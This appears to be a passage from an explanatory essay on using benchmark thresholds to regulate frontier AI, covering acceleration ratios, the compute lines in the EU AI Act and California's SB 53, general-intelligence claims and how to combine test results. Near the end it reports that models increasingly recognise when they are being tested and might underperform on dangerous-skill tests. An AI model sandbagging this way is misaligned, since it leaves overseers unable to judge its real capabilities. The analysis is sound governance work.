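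Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart of Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, which is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.66. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead gives 3.29, but that model was released only 61 days before Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own ratios for the same launch were 1.86 and 4.28, depending on the break date, so all four ratios are below the threshold of five.

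They agree partly because the threshold is so high. At that baseline, Anthropic would need to gain about 20 points in three months, while Mythos Preview scored 16 points above a model released more than four months earlier. The test would also miss a company that moved at twice its baseline for a year, because its ratio would stay at two even though it made the same 12 months of extra progress. The proposed floor therefore detects a short burst but not the kind of slower acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic, which could be enough to trigger Anthropic's own policy.

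Using launch dates creates another weakness. Suppose a model scores 21 points above its predecessor and launches 92 days after it. With the same baseline, the ratio is 5.1, which crosses the threshold. If the company waits two more weeks, the ratio falls to 4.4. Anterola and colleagues warn that a company could delay a launch to keep the ratio below the threshold. They would prefer to use the date when a model becomes available inside the company, but outsiders often don't know it, so enforcing the threshold might require audits.

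The paper also acknowledges that the test measures past progress. A new model's score reflects research done before that model could help, so progress may already be faster by the time the threshold is crossed. Like any ratio of slopes, the test can't identify what caused a speed-up. Anterola and colleagues argue that this may not matter, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for other risks whether or not AI caused it.

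### What the law counts

The main laws on frontier models start with the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million.

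Only the European law gives benchmarks a formal role. Article 51 allows benchmarks to be used in assessing high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute line. Annex XIII lists benchmark results among the criteria for this decision, alongside the model's size, autonomy and number of users. The Act does not name a test or a passing score. SB 53 doesn't use benchmarks to define a frontier model. It lets large developers choose their own capability tests but requires them to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident.

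Computing power has real advantages as a legal trigger. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on the harness, the grader or luck. But it is a measure of what went into a model, and some models do much more than others with the same amount. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how far the two kinds of threshold can diverge. IT之家 reports that it uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. A common approximation is:

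training compute = 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text

By this formula, Kimi would cross the European line after about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian line after about 160 trillion. Large models have typically trained on tens of trillions, and reinforcement learning adds to the total. Kimi is therefore probably above the European line but may well be below the Californian one, in which case the model at the top of Terminal-Bench 4.0 isn't a frontier model under Californian law.

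### From a solved puzzle to general intelligence

Declaring general intelligence requires the largest inference from a single score, because it treats performance on a few tasks as evidence about nearly all tasks. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model saturates ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI).

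The two statements are compatible. OpenAI's claim is about the test, and it holds only for the harness on which Astra scored 99.9%, because the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness. A puzzle test that people find easy is most useful for finding gaps. If a model can't learn a simple game that most people can learn, it lacks something that general intelligence would presumably include. Once it can learn the game, that gap has closed, but others may remain.

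The history of these puzzles supports this caution. CAISI measured Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 63% on ARC-AGI-2. When the next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March, no model scored above about 0.5%. Success on the older puzzles was therefore not proof of a general ability to solve new ones.

Astra also has weaknesses that puzzle games would not reveal. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 expert-written tasks in which models build financial spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists Astra first with a pass rate of 15.8%. This score doesn't settle whether Astra is generally intelligent either, since most people couldn't build those spreadsheets. But there is no obvious reason to treat the 99.9% as decisive and ignore the 15.8%. Anyone claiming that a model is generally intelligent needs to say what range of work they mean and test the model on a sample of it.

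### The appeal of a single number

Despite these problems, there is a good case for a single threshold. Everyone can see in advance where the line is, and a company doesn't need a panel of experts to find out whether it has crossed the line. In Snorkel AI's table, a full run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 costs about $100 to $10,000 per model. By contrast, METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic took eleven weeks, and outsiders still can't check most of the evidence.

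A numerical threshold is also harder to reinterpret once the result is known. Anterola and colleagues describe how a written one can be reinterpreted. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses the threshold if it could "significantly help" certain groups to make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than those of the past. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company wrote that this wording, taken at face value, might already cover many models. It called that reading too literal, judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold and said it would probably revise the text. Anthropic may be right about the risk, but a threshold doesn't constrain a company much if the company can change its meaning after testing a model.

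A single-benchmark threshold is precise only if it specifies the test conditions as well as the score. A threshold of "50% on Terminal-Bench" leaves a developer free to choose the version, the harness and the other settings. A company can also comply with a precise rule that measures the wrong thing. METR reported in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic checks in SWE-bench Verified. A threshold based on those checks would be clear and inexpensive to apply, but it would overstate how much usable software a model can write.

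### Rules that allow for error

Using several tests reduces the influence of any one of them, but the effect depends on the rule for combining them. If a model must pass three independent tests like the one with 43 problems, a model with a true rate of 45% qualifies less than 2% of the time, but one with a true rate of 55% qualifies only 42% of the time. If passing any one test is enough, the weaker model qualifies 59% of the time. Requiring a pass on every test suits a claim that a model is frontier-class in all areas. A safety rule should generally count a pass on any one test, particularly when the tests cover different dangers, because a model that is bad at biology can still be dangerous at hacking.

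An average is a compromise between the two, but it can hide a dangerous strength behind ordinary scores elsewhere.

Intervals also have to work differently for different purposes. On the 43-problem test, a model whose true rate is exactly 50% solves 28 or more only about 3% of the time, and 15 or fewer equally rarely. This suggests three zones:

| Problems solved | For a claim to be frontier-class | For a safety duty |
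|---|---|---|
| 28 to 43 | Well supported | Apply it |
| 16 to 27 | Undecided | Apply it provisionally and investigate |
| 0 to 15 | Poorly supported | Not triggered by this test |

The undecided zone is wide because the test is small, but reporting it is more honest than declaring a pass at 22 and a fail at 21. For example, Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people plan biological attacks, the measured benefit rose from 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 to 1.97 times with Claude Opus 4.5, just below a preset threshold of 2. The samples were small and the results had no margins of error, so the true benefit could easily have been on either side of the threshold.

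Held-out questions make it harder for answers to leak or be memorised. They don't seem to automatically favour established developers, since Kimi had the best score in its table on AutomationBench-AA, whose 657 tasks are private. But keeping questions private doesn't help if a model can tell that it is being tested. In November 2026, METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to distinguish tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because something in the environment looks fake. A model that recognises a test of dangerous skills might score below its ability, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks those skills than a high score is that it has them.

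The most promising use of a single score is to start an investigation. A low cutoff, such as 16 problems out of 43, would rarely miss a model that belonged above the line, but it would also flag many weaker ones, including 44% of those with a true success rate of 35%. That is acceptable if the next step is a few more tests or a short expert review, but wasteful if every flagged model leads to months of work. The EU AI Act already has a somewhat similar structure, because a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk.

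Closer study of a model brings back the judgement and delay that a fixed number avoids. A company could keep selling the model while the review drags on, or dispute the evidence until a newer model has replaced it. Keeping the safeguards in place from the first alarm until the review ends would help limit this, because the company would gain nothing by prolonging the review.
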